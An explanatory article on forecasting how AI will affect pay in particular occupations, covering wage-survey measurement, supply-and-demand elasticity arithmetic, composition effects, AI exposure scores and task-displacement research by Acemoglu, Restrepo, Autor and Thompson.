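# Forecasting what AI will do to pay in an occupation: methods, track record and how confident a forecast can be

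## What a forecast of an occupation's pay has to predict

A forecast of occupational pay is an estimate of what people in an occupation will earn at a stated future date. Governments have long published projections of how many jobs each occupation will have, but few organizations project wages. The subject has drawn more attention since artificial intelligence (AI) began to do a large share of the work in some well-paid occupations, especially software development. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects most of AI's effect on employment to come in computing, arts and media, business administration and law. This does not show what will happen to pay, because an occupation can lose workers while those who remain earn more.

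Two people could agree today that pay for computer programmers will fall over the next three years, look up the same statistics afterward, and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

### Which pay, and whose

Suppose the average programmer earns $100,000 today and $108,000 three years from now. Nominal pay, the dollar amount, rises 8 percent. If prices rise 10 percent over those three years, real pay, which is pay adjusted for inflation, falls 1.8 percent (1.08 divided by 1.10 is 0.982). If average pay in other occupations rises 13 percent, relative pay, which is pay compared with that average, falls 4.4 percent (1.08 divided by 1.13 is 0.956). A forecast that programmers' pay would fall is therefore wrong about nominal pay but right about real and relative pay.

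Programmers' pay has recently followed a similar pattern. Wagedex, a site that republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data, gives their median annual pay as $86,550 in May 2019 and $100,390 in May 2025, a nominal rise of 16.0 percent. The median rise across 749 occupations was 24.5 percent, so programmers' pay fell about 7 percent relative to the typical occupation. It fell about 9 percent relative to the median hourly wage of all US workers, which rose 28 percent, from $19.14 in the bureau's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to $24.51 six years later.

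An average can also be a mean or a median. The mean is total pay divided by the number of workers, and the median is the wage that half of them exceed. In May 2025, the mean and median for programmers were close, at $50.56 and $48.26 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). For personal financial advisors, the mean was $75.32 and the median was $50.51. If the highest-earning advisors had a bad year, the mean would fall but the median might not change.

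A forecast also has to define what counts as pay. Compensation means wages plus benefits, bonuses and equity, but most occupational statistics cover only wages. The bureau's main survey includes commissions, tips and production bonuses, but excludes overtime, other bonuses and the employer's spending on benefits. An employer who cuts the year-end bonus and the health plan but keeps salaries the same therefore lowers compensation without changing the official wage. The statistics can also miss changes in hours. For most occupations, the bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying an hourly wage by 2,080 hours, so a programmer who goes from five days a week to four at the same hourly wage loses a fifth of their earnings with no change in the published figure.

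The claim is also vague about whose pay will fall. Employers seldom cut the pay of current staff and find it much easier to offer new hires less. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's workers are entrants (people newly hired into it), who accept 10 percent less than entrants did before, and the rest are incumbents (people already in it), who get raises of 3 percent. If the two groups start from similar pay, the occupation's average pay rises by 1.7 percent, though a graduate looking for a first job would reasonably say that pay had fallen.

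### Where the figures come from

Most statements about pay by occupation in the United States are based on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS). Twice a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and its state partners ask between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces what jobs their employees do and what they earn. According to *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, the bureau produces estimates for about 830 occupations by pooling six rounds of the survey, collected over three years. The pooled sample includes about 1.1 million of 8.8 million workplaces, and about 66 percent of the eligible workplaces in it replied. For workplaces that did not reply or were not sampled, the bureau uses a model to estimate jobs and wages from similar workplaces that replied, usually ten.

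The Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, collects workers' age, education and weekly earnings from households. OEWS collects none of these from individuals, but the household survey's sample for any single occupation is small. Its earnings figures also exclude the self-employed, as the notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series explain. OEWS excludes them too, so neither survey would show a collapse in freelance programmers' rates.

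Surveys of employers and households give very different counts of programmers. OEWS counts 92,230 in May 2025, while Data USA's *Computer programmers* page, which uses household data from the Census Bureau, lists 297,506 in 2024, with average pay of $109,826. Much of the gap probably arises because people describe their own jobs in a household survey, whereas Bureau of Labor Statistics staff classify the jobs in OEWS by the duties employers report. Many people who call themselves programmers do the work of software developers, an occupation with 1.7 million jobs and a mean wage of $148,100.

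Private companies that run payrolls for employers are another source of pay data. Their records can follow the same person from month to month, which helps distinguish a raise from a change in who is employed, but they cover only the companies' own clients.

OEWS has the most detail on occupations, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis". One reason is that each estimate pools six survey rounds. Programmers' median pay rose 1.7 percent, from $98,670 in May 2024 to $100,390 in May 2025, but the two figures have four of their six rounds in common.

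The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates older survey answers by multiplying them by an estimate of how wages have changed since then. It makes this estimate for 22 broad groups of occupations, not for each occupation. For the May 2025 figures, it adjusted programmers' wages from November 2022 by the wage growth of computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, a group of 5.3 million jobs of which programmers hold fewer than one in fifty. This is a problem for anyone looking for AI's effects, because they need to see when one occupation's pay diverges from that of related occupations.

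If programmers' pay dropped 10 percent between November 2028 and May 2029 while pay in the rest of the group did not change, only one of the six survey rounds behind the May 2029 estimate would contain the lower wages, and the published fall might be 2 or 3 percent. The last of the older answers would not leave the pool until the May 2032 estimate. Publication adds a further delay. The May 2025 figures, for example, came out in May 2026.

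Changes in definition and method also limit comparisons over time. Data scientists have no OEWS figures before May 2021, because the earlier classification did not include the occupation. Market research analysts have a longer series, but a 2010 revision widened the definition to include people who create marketing campaigns, so the earlier and later figures describe different groups of workers. The bureau also changed its estimation method in 2021 and its handling of wages in 2022. The comparison of programmers' pay in 2019 and 2025 crosses both changes, so its result is approximate. May 2022 to May 2025 is the earliest three-year span that crosses neither.

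Workers can move between occupational categories even when the definitions don't change. The bureau classifies someone who does two kinds of work under the occupation that requires more skill. Suppose AI takes over routine coding, and the best-paid tenth of programmers spend the time saved on designing systems. The bureau would then count them as software developers. According to Wagedex, they each earn at least $160,460. Without them, the mean for the remaining programmers would fall from $105,170 to about $99,000 or less, a drop of roughly 6 percent or more, even if nobody's pay had changed.

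Sampling error matters less than this, but it can still distort a forecast of a small change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* gives a relative standard error of 0.5 percent for programmers' mean wage, when OEWS counted 320,100 of them. The occupation is now less than a third of that size, so I assume a round 1 percent. Two estimates three years apart share no survey rounds, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of the change is about 1.4 percent (the square root of 1² + 1²). The 90 percent range then extends about 2.3 percentage points either side of the measured change, so a measured fall of 2 percent is compatible with no fall. That range doesn't account for misreported wages, or for the possibility that workplaces that don't answer the survey pay differently from those that do.

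Despite these faults, forecasters have no better measure with the same detail. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, an online forecasting community, uses OEWS to settle its questions about occupations. The questions specify that the 2025 definitions will apply even if occupations are later reclassified, and any forecast of occupational pay could take the same precaution.

There is no official forecast of pay by occupation to look up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* describes projections of the economy, the labor force and employment, but none of pay by occupation. The projections run ten years ahead, currently from 2025 to 2035, and give figures only for the final year. Readers of the bureau's career guide could easily miss the lack of a pay forecast, because the guide shows pay next to a projection of jobs. One edition of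 its *Computer Programmers* page lists median pay of $98,670, measured in 2024, beside an outlook of minus 6 percent for 2024 to 2034, which is the projected change in the number of jobs.

### From a fall in demand to a fall in pay

A forecaster who expects AI to reduce the need for programmers still has to work out how that will affect programmers' pay. The standard method is to estimate how far the wage must move before the number of workers employers want equals the number of people willing to do the work. The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how employers and workers respond when the wage rises 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers reduce the number of workers they want, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows.

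Write the change in each quantity as a shift, which would happen even at an unchanged wage, plus a response to the wage:

change in workers demanded = demand shift − demand elasticity × change in log wage

change in workers supplied = supply shift + supply elasticity × change in log wage

Setting the two equal and solving for the wage gives:

change in log wage = (demand shift − supply shift) / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

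For small changes, a change in the logarithm of the wage is close to the percentage change. Suppose AI cuts the demand for programmers by 15 percent, supply does not shift, the demand elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is 2. Pay falls by 15 / 3, or 5 percent. If programmers find it harder to move to other work, so that the supply elasticity is only 0.5, pay falls by 15 / 1.5, or 10 percent. If the supply elasticity is 2 but news about AI also puts students off the occupation and reduces supply by 6 percent, pay falls by (15 − 6) / 3, or 3 percent.

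Putting each wage change back into the demand equation gives the change in employment. The last row of the table adds a case in which supply shifts inward by more than demand does.

| Demand shift | Supply shift | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15% | 0 | 1 | 2 | −5% | −10% |
| −15% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −10% | −5% |
| −15% | −6% | 1 | 2 | −3% | −12% |
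| −15% | −18% | 1 | 2 | +1% | −16% |

Demand falls by the same 15 percent in every row, and the rows with larger job losses have smaller pay losses. Someone who correctly predicted that programming would lose 16 percent of its jobs, and inferred that pay would drop, would be wrong about pay. Exposure scores, which measure how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, can at best help predict the demand shift, so the forecaster has to find the other three numbers elsewhere.

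The elasticities also depend on the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Within three years, most programmers have few ways to leave the occupation without losing money, and students halfway through a computing degree tend to finish it. Over ten years, people retrain, retire or choose another subject. The supply of workers is therefore less elastic over the shorter horizon, so the same fall in demand lowers pay more.

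The formula assumes that pay adjusts until the market clears. If employers hold salaries steady and stop hiring, the fall in demand first leaves programmers without work, and affects pay later or through smaller raises. The formula gives the change in real pay, or in relative pay if the forecaster measures both shifts against the rest of the economy. It leaves out inflation, so a forecast of nominal pay also has to include a forecast of general wage growth.

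### When the average moves and pay does not

The formula treats all workers in an occupation as alike, but the occupation's published average pay can change when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody gets a raise or a pay cut. This is called a composition effect.

An occupation's mean pay can rise even when every rate of pay in it falls. Suppose an occupation has four juniors on $60,000 and six seniors on $110,000, so the mean is $90,000. Over three years, employers cut both rates by 5 percent, to $57,000 and $104,500, and three juniors leave without being replaced. The seven who remain earn $97,714 on average, 8.6 percent more than the original mean.

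The median does not always avoid this problem. In this example it falls by 5 percent, as it should, because a senior is in the middle of the pay ranking both before and after. But if the group started with six juniors and four seniors and lost four juniors, the median would rise from $60,000 to $104,500.

This matters for AI because a halt in junior hiring is one of the likelier ways for an occupation to shrink, and it raises average pay. Average pay can also fall when an employer persuades its highest-paid staff to retire. Holding the mix of junior and senior workers fixed corrects for both effects. One way to do this is to average the changes in the junior and senior rates, weighted by the original number of workers in each group, which gives the correct answer of minus 5 percent in both versions of the example. The bureau's Employment Cost Index uses fixed weights of this kind, but only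 for broad groups of occupations. OEWS collects no information on age or experience, so nobody can make the correction from OEWS alone.

### Base rates, intervals and calibration

Once the claim about programmers specifies a measure of pay, a source and a date, a forecaster can assign it a probability. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. The base rate depends heavily on how pay is defined. With or without AI, about half of all occupations will by definition have slower pay growth than the median occupation over any three years. Falls in nominal pay are much rarer, since inflation pushes most wages up. A 55 percent chance that programmers' pay will fall is therefore close to the base rate if it refers to relative pay, but far above it if it refers to nominal pay.

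A single probability does not show how large the change might be, so forecasters also use a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Suppose someone's central forecast is that real pay will fall 3 percent, with an 80 percent interval from a fall of 9 percent to a rise of 3 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is still about a 26 percent chance that pay will not fall. The interval has to be wider than the range that comes from sampling error, which reflects only how well a survey measures pay on a given date. It must also cover recessions, inflation, new AI models and everything else that could affect pay before the forecast date.

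Metaculus defines a forecaster as well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. One outcome can't test calibration, because a forecaster who gave a 74 percent chance that programmers' real pay would fall may still be perfectly calibrated if it rises. Testing a method takes many forecasts, and forecasts for 800 occupations over the same three years provide far fewer than 800 independent tests, because a recession or a burst of inflation moves pay in most of them together. A good record on short-range forecasts is also weak evidence about long-range ones, and Metaculus acknowledges that its questions on occupations look further ahead than most of the questions behind its record.

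## The view that exposed occupations will lose pay

The most direct argument for a fall in pay is that if AI can do part of an occupation's work cheaply, employers need fewer hours of that work from people. Workers trained for the occupation cannot quickly switch to another, so they compete for the remaining hours, and their pay falls relative to pay in other occupations. Turning this argument into a forecast requires an exposure score for the occupation and a model of the labor market that converts the lost work into a change in pay.

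### Building an exposure score

Most exposure scores for US occupations start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor that lists the tasks workers perform in each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used it in *GPTs are GPTs* to build the score that most later research relies on. Their version of O\*NET had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They had people rate a subset of the tasks and about 2,000 broader work activities, and used the AI model GPT-4 to rate every task.

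A task scores 1 if the LLM alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require more software built around the LLM, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with double weight for the tasks that O\*NET lists as core.

Suppose an occupation has three core tasks: writing code (1), testing it (0.5) and meeting clients (0). It also has two supplemental tasks, writing manuals (1) and training colleagues (0). The score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 0.5. If the software that testing requires gets no credit, the score falls to 0.375, and if it gets full credit, the score rises to 0.625. Weighting tasks by time instead can change the score just as much. If workers spend half their time with clients, 20 percent each on writing and testing code, and 5 percent on each supplemental task, the score is 0.35.

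The average occupation scored 0.30 on the human ratings, or between 0.14 and 0.46 depending on how much credit unbuilt software received. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 19 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. They listed several weaknesses. The raters knew LLMs well but not the occupations, and barbers received fairly high exposure scores. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on only about 66 percent of ratings on the main measure. The definition of exposure covers both tools that help workers and tools that replace them, so a high score does not by itself imply a loss of work.

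Newer scores use records of how people use AI. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it at 0.5 or more and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) gives the usage threshold as 100 observations, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic. A task that people hand over to Claude completely gets full weight, and a task on which Claude only assists gets half. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

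Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, are in occupations with zero observed exposure. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent.

Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft took a similar approach in *Working with AI* (2025). They matched conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to the work activities in O\*NET, and scored each occupation by how often people used the chatbot for its activities and how well the chatbot performed them.

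### How far the scores disagree

Most recent scores agree that desk work is more exposed than physical work, which can make them look more consistent than they are. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three AI models rated the same 17,951 tasks, first ruling out those that require a physical presence. Each model's scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but only 0.38 to 0.43 among the tasks that were not ruled out. Knowing that programmers are more exposed than roofers does little to help forecast programmers' pay. Comparing programmers with accountants, engineers and lawyers is more useful, but the scores agree much less on those comparisons.

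Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rubric to three newer AI models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between them, and the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which rates how much work people could delegate to AI agents, the headline figure was 51.4 percent with one Claude model and 35.3 percent with another. Each model gave nearly the same answers when asked again, so averaging repeated answers from one model would not remove the difference. The three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* agreed more closely, with average task scores of 29, 30 and 34 out of 100.

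Some of the differences come from how exposure is defined rather than from AI's abilities. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks, assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. Their largest disagreement with the 2023 scores was over how much credit to give tasks that depend on software nobody has built yet. Their main index has fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if these tasks get half credit, as in the original, and more if they get none. Data can't settle how much credit is right, because that depends on how much unrealized potential one wants to count as exposure today.

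The method of averaging has a similar effect. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives computer and mathematical occupations an exposure of 0.74, based on the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, with every task and occupation weighted equally. Anthropic's figure of 94 percent for the same group uses the same ratings but weights them by working time and employment.

Scores from observed use avoid some of this guesswork, but they depend on who uses a particular product. Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise conversations, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the source of the conversation data. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest.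 Switching from Claude's consumer data to its enterprise data reversed the sign, which could change a researcher's conclusion about whether exposure reduced or increased employment.

Exposure scores from before the current generation of AI often measure something other than exposure to it. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a recent exposure measure has a rank correlation of 0.80 with a 2021 index of AI exposure, about zero with an index of software exposure, and −0.47 with an index of robot exposure. The index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) is negatively correlated with several older indices, including Frey and Osborne's.

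Official job projections provide a limited check on this view. Anthropic found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth over ten years for every 10 points of observed exposure. That would put programmers' projected growth about 4.5 percentage points below that of an otherwise similar occupation with no observed exposure. Eloundou and colleagues' scores alone showed no such relationship. When Yin and Ogut adjusted Anthropic's measure to reflect the mix of occupations in the workforce, the relationship shrank by 45 percent. Even a close match would be weak evidence about pay, because the projections are forecasts of jobs.

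### How losing tasks lowers pay

Much of the case for falling pay rests on evidence from earlier automation. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) and its supplement treat production as a list of tasks, each done by a machine or by the group of workers with the advantage in it. Automation moves some of these tasks from workers to machines, which the paper calls task displacement.

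This affects pay in three ways. The displaced group does fewer tasks, so its share of the value of output falls, and its members must accept lower wages to find enough work in the tasks they still have. Production also becomes cheaper, output grows and demand rises for every task that people still do. Finally, some displaced workers move into tasks that other groups were doing, which spreads part of the loss to those groups.

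Leaving aside this movement between groups and other kinds of technical progress, the wage equation is:

change in log wage of a group = (1 / λ) × (growth in output + shift in demand toward the group's industries − task displacement)

Growth in output is the same for every group and reflects the benefit of higher productivity. The shift in demand is positive if spending moves toward the industries where the group works. Task displacement is the share of the group's work that machines have taken over. The remaining term, λ (lambda), measures how easily the economy substitutes one task for another when their prices change. When substitution is difficult, λ is low, and wages must fall further before employers have a use for the displaced workers.

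Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5. If automation takes 10 percent of a group's tasks, output grows 3 percent and demand does not shift between industries, the group's real wage falls by (10 − 3) / 0.5, or about 14 percent. Under the same conditions, the real wage of a group that loses only 2 percent of its tasks rises by about 2 percent. Displaced workers would narrow this gap by competing for the second group's jobs.

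To test the theory, they divided the US workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether people were born in the country. They then tried to explain the change in each group's average hourly wage between 1980 and 2016. A machinist who becomes a janitor drops out of the average wage for machinists but stays in the same group, so using groups avoids this problem with occupational averages.

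No survey records task displacement, so they estimated it from three quantities:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned in the industry × the group's relative specialization in routine jobs there × percentage fall in labor's share of the industry's income)

Suppose a group earns 40 percent of its wages in car manufacturing, its members there are 1.5 times as likely as the industry's average worker to hold a routine job, and labor's share of the industry's income falls by 20 percent. The industry then adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 20, or 12 percentage points, to the group's displacement. Because labor's share can fall for reasons other than automation, a second version of the measure uses only the part of the fall attributed to robots, specialized machinery and software.

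Groups with 10 percentage points more displacement had wage growth about 16 percent lower over the period. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that displacement accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the differences in wage growth between groups in the US. The relationship held when they controlled for changes in market power and the decline of unions.

This is strong evidence that displacement can hold down pay for decades, but weaker support for a three-year forecast. The 16 percent difference built up over 36 years, or about 1.3 percent every three years. If AI displaced 10 percent of an occupation's tasks in three years and the same relationship held, the full 16 percent difference would appear within those three years, but we can't tell from a slow historical process whether wages would react that fast. The estimates also describe relative pay. Growth in output affects all groups alike, so we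 can't tell from a comparison between groups whether automation raised or lowered their real wages overall.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement after it had happened. Someone forecasting 2029 pay doesn't know how far labor's share of income will fall by then. They have to use an exposure score instead, and researchers disagree about how to score exposure.

### A worked example

The supply and demand formula can turn the same reasoning into a forecast for a single occupation. Suppose the occupation has an exposure score of 60 percent, and employers adopt AI for half of the exposed work within three years. Under the usual rubric, a task counts as exposed if AI can halve the time it takes, so suppose AI saves exactly half. AI then displaces 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent, of the occupation's working time.

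Next, suppose that doing the displaced work with AI, including subscriptions and checking, costs 30 percent less than paying people to do it, the same saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for past automation. If wages make up almost all of the occupation's costs and competition passes the saving on to customers, the price of its services falls by 15 × 0.3, or 4.5 percent. If customers buy 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, they buy 4.5 percent more, so the demand for workers falls by 15 − 4.5, or 10.5 percent.

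If employers need the remaining tasks in fixed proportions, the demand elasticity for workers is about the same as the customers' price elasticity, here 1. With a supply elasticity of 2, pay falls by 10.5 / (1 + 2), or 3.5 percent. In symbols:

change in pay = −displaced share × (1 − price elasticity × cost saving) / (price elasticity + supply elasticity)

The table changes the assumptions. AI saves half the time on adopted tasks in every row.

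| Exposure score | Adoption | Cost saving | Price elasticity | Supply elasticity | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 1 | 2 | −3.5% |
| 35% | 50% | 30% | 1 | 2 | −2.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 30% | 1 | 2 | −5.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 1 | 2 | −4.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 1 | 2 | −1.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | −7.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −12.8% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 4 | 2 | +0.5% |

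With the same exposure score and adoption, the forecast ranges from a fall of almost 13 percent to a slight rise. A better exposure score would not narrow that range, because the range comes from differences in the cost saving and the elasticities.

A large cost saving from AI does less harm to pay than a small one, because it lowers prices more and attracts more customers. The worst case for workers is AI that is only just cheap enough for employers to adopt. Economists call this "so-so" automation, a term Autor and Thompson (2026) use in *Expertise* when summarizing the standard theory.

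The last row shows that pay rises only if the price elasticity is greater than 1 divided by the cost saving. With a saving of 30 percent, customers would have to buy more than 3.3 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price. This high threshold is the best reason to expect pay to fall wherever AI displaces work and saves employers only a moderate amount. But if AI did the work almost for free, an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough to prevent the fall.

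### A structural prediction of AI's effect on wages

A structural model calculates wages from estimates or assumptions about how workers and employers make decisions. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one to predict how AI will change expected wages in the United States. The model covers 14 training paths, such as computer science, law, engineering and technical manual work, each leading to one or more occupations.

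In the model, young people choose a path by comparing its expected wage, its risk and its cost to them. Palazzo measures AI's expected effect on demand by how much the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year job projections changed between the 2021 and 2024 editions. These changes range from about −20 to +20 percent across occupations. The uncertainty is based on the gap between what AI could do, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues, and what people use it for, as measured by Anthropic. The standard deviation of AI's effect is half that gap, before a rescaling. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 94 percent on the first measure and 33 percent on the second, so their standard deviation before rescaling would be about 30 points.

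Expected wages range from 6 percent below to 6 percent above their 2022 medians. The range is narrow partly because fewer people train for a path when demand for it falls, and the resulting shortage supports the wages of those who do. Risk also discourages people from training, which supports wages in the same way. Architecture, the most uncertain path, loses 4 percent of its workers even though expected demand for them rises, because cautious students avoid it.

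This range shows how expected wages differ between paths. It is not a margin of error, and the actual wage in any one path could be well outside it. Each path also averages over many occupations, so a large drop in programmers' pay could appear as only a small change in the average for everyone who studied computer science.

Projected changes in jobs are also a flawed measure of demand, because they already include workers' response to lower pay. In the earlier example of programmers, a 15 percent fall in demand reduced employment by 10 percent and pay by 5 percent. A forecaster who mistook the 10 percent for the fall in demand would predict a pay cut of only 3.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics may also have revised its projections between 2021 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI.

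Finally, the model describes people who train when young and work when older, so it predicts wages after a generation has adjusted. Over three years, most workers have already trained. If nobody changed path, a 10 percent fall in demand would lower pay by 10 percent under the model's wage equation. With Palazzo's parameter values, pay in a path with a twentieth of all workers falls by about 7.9 percent once people have adjusted. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that pay losses are largest early on, provided that demand also falls early.

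### What must hold for exposure to predict pay

The view assumes that, by the forecast date, employers will have adopted AI for the tasks it can do. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all delay adoption. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills, a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed but that Anthropic did not observe people using Claude for. Low use of one company's product doesn't prove low adoption, though, because employers may use a competitor's model or a specialized tool. According to a Brookings review, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. A forecaster has to judge whether those occupations are protected or will be affected later, and can't tell which from an exposure score.

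Adopting AI also has to save employers money. The usual rubric measures time and leaves out the price of the AI, the cost of connecting it to an employer's systems and the cost of its mistakes. These costs can fall quickly, which makes adoption more likely but also increases the savings, and larger savings soften the effect on pay.

AI must then replace paid hours instead of making each hour more valuable. If a programmer finishes code in half the time and the employer uses the other half for projects it could not previously afford, AI has displaced tasks, but demand for programmers may not fall. According to Anthropic's summary of research by Hampole and colleagues (2025), higher average exposure reduces demand for labor, but this can be offset when exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, which frees workers to do the others. The effect on pay also depends on the expertise that the remaining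 tasks require, which exposure scores do not measure.

For pay to fall, workers must also be slow to leave the occupation, and new ones must keep arriving for some time. This is the condition most likely to hold within three years, because the supply of workers adjusts less over a short period, especially in occupations that require long training. But if employers hire fewer beginners and leave salaries unchanged, the main losers will be people who never get into the occupation, and its average pay will not reflect their lost earnings.

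## The view that pay can hold or rise in an exposed occupation

Exposure scores measure how much of an occupation's work AI could take over, but not how difficult the remaining work is. Some economists argue that this difficulty determines whether pay rises or falls, so pay can rise in one exposed occupation and fall in another with the same score. Pay can also hold steady when demand falls, because employers stop hiring, less experienced workers leave, and young people choose other careers.

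### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks examined stock, compiled inventories and calculated prices. Computers later took over much of this routine work, but Autor and Thompson found that by 2018 pay and employment had moved in opposite directions in the two occupations. The table shows average hourly pay after inflation.

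| Occupation | Real pay, 1980 | Real pay, 2018 | Change | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Average real pay across all workers rose by roughly 25 percent over the same period. Relative to that average, accounting clerks gained about 10 percent and inventory clerks lost about 30 percent.

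Autor and Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, all of which each worker must do. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveler knows why each cost arose. Someone with the expertise to do the hardest task can also do the easier ones, but the reverse is not true, so the hardest task determines who can enter the occupation. The fewer people who can do it, the more the occupation pays.

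Accounting software removed mostly easy tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left accounting clerks with problems that require training and judgment. Each clerk could spend more time on this valuable work, and people who could do only simple bookkeeping no longer qualified. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. The remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do it, and those who entered the job held pay down.

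In the formal model, automation starts with the easiest tasks in the economy and works upward. Until it reaches an occupation's hardest task, each advance makes workers in that occupation more productive and raises their pay. The number of workers stays the same, so the occupation shrinks only relative to those that have just opened up to everyone. Once machines can do the hardest task, anyone can do the remaining tasks, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work. A long rise in pay is therefore not evidence that pay will keep rising.

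Autor and Thompson assume in their model that customers respond strongly enough to lower prices that higher productivity never reduces the value of an occupation's work. They acknowledge another plausible explanation for the fall in accounting jobs: productivity may have grown faster than the demand for bookkeeping. In that case, employers would have needed fewer clerks whether or not the remaining work had become harder.

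### Testing the idea on 303 occupations

Two clerical occupations can illustrate the theory but are too few to test it. Autor and Thompson tested it by measuring changes in expertise, pay and employment in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

They estimated expertise from the words in official task descriptions. Specialists develop their own terms for things that other people rarely discuss, so a word that is rare and confined to one subject suggests specialized work. Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading. The guide's index is:

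frequency index = 10 × (log₁₀ of U + 4)

Here U is how often the word appears, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance", which is almost 1,000 times rarer, scores 30.5. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100 so that higher numbers mean more expertise. They then averaged the word scores in each task and the task scores in each occupation.

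The method can misstate how much expertise a task requires. "Mop" is a fairly rare word in books, so it looks specialized. Autor and Thompson reduced such errors with a list of 3,000 words that most fourth graders know. Vague phrases such as "prepare plans" make managers' work look simpler than it is. Even so, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 16 percent more in 1980 and 31 percent more in 2018. Differences in education explained only part of these pay gaps.

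To find out which tasks had changed, Autor and Thompson compared a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with the 2018 edition of O\*NET. The two sources rarely describe the same task in the same words, so the researchers used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They set the threshold for a match after checking 600 proposed pairs by hand. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems.

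The main results, leaving out adjustments for 12 broad groups of occupations, are:

change in log pay = 0.175 × change in expertise + 0.334 × change in number of tasks

change in log employment = −0.510 × change in expertise + 1.430 × change in number of tasks

If the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations, pay rises by about 1.8 percent and employment falls by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. If the occupation loses a tenth of its tasks and average expertise stays the same, pay falls by about 3.3 percent and employment by about 14 percent. Both expertise estimates are statistically significant, with standard errors of about 0.5 percentage points for pay and 2 percentage points for employment.

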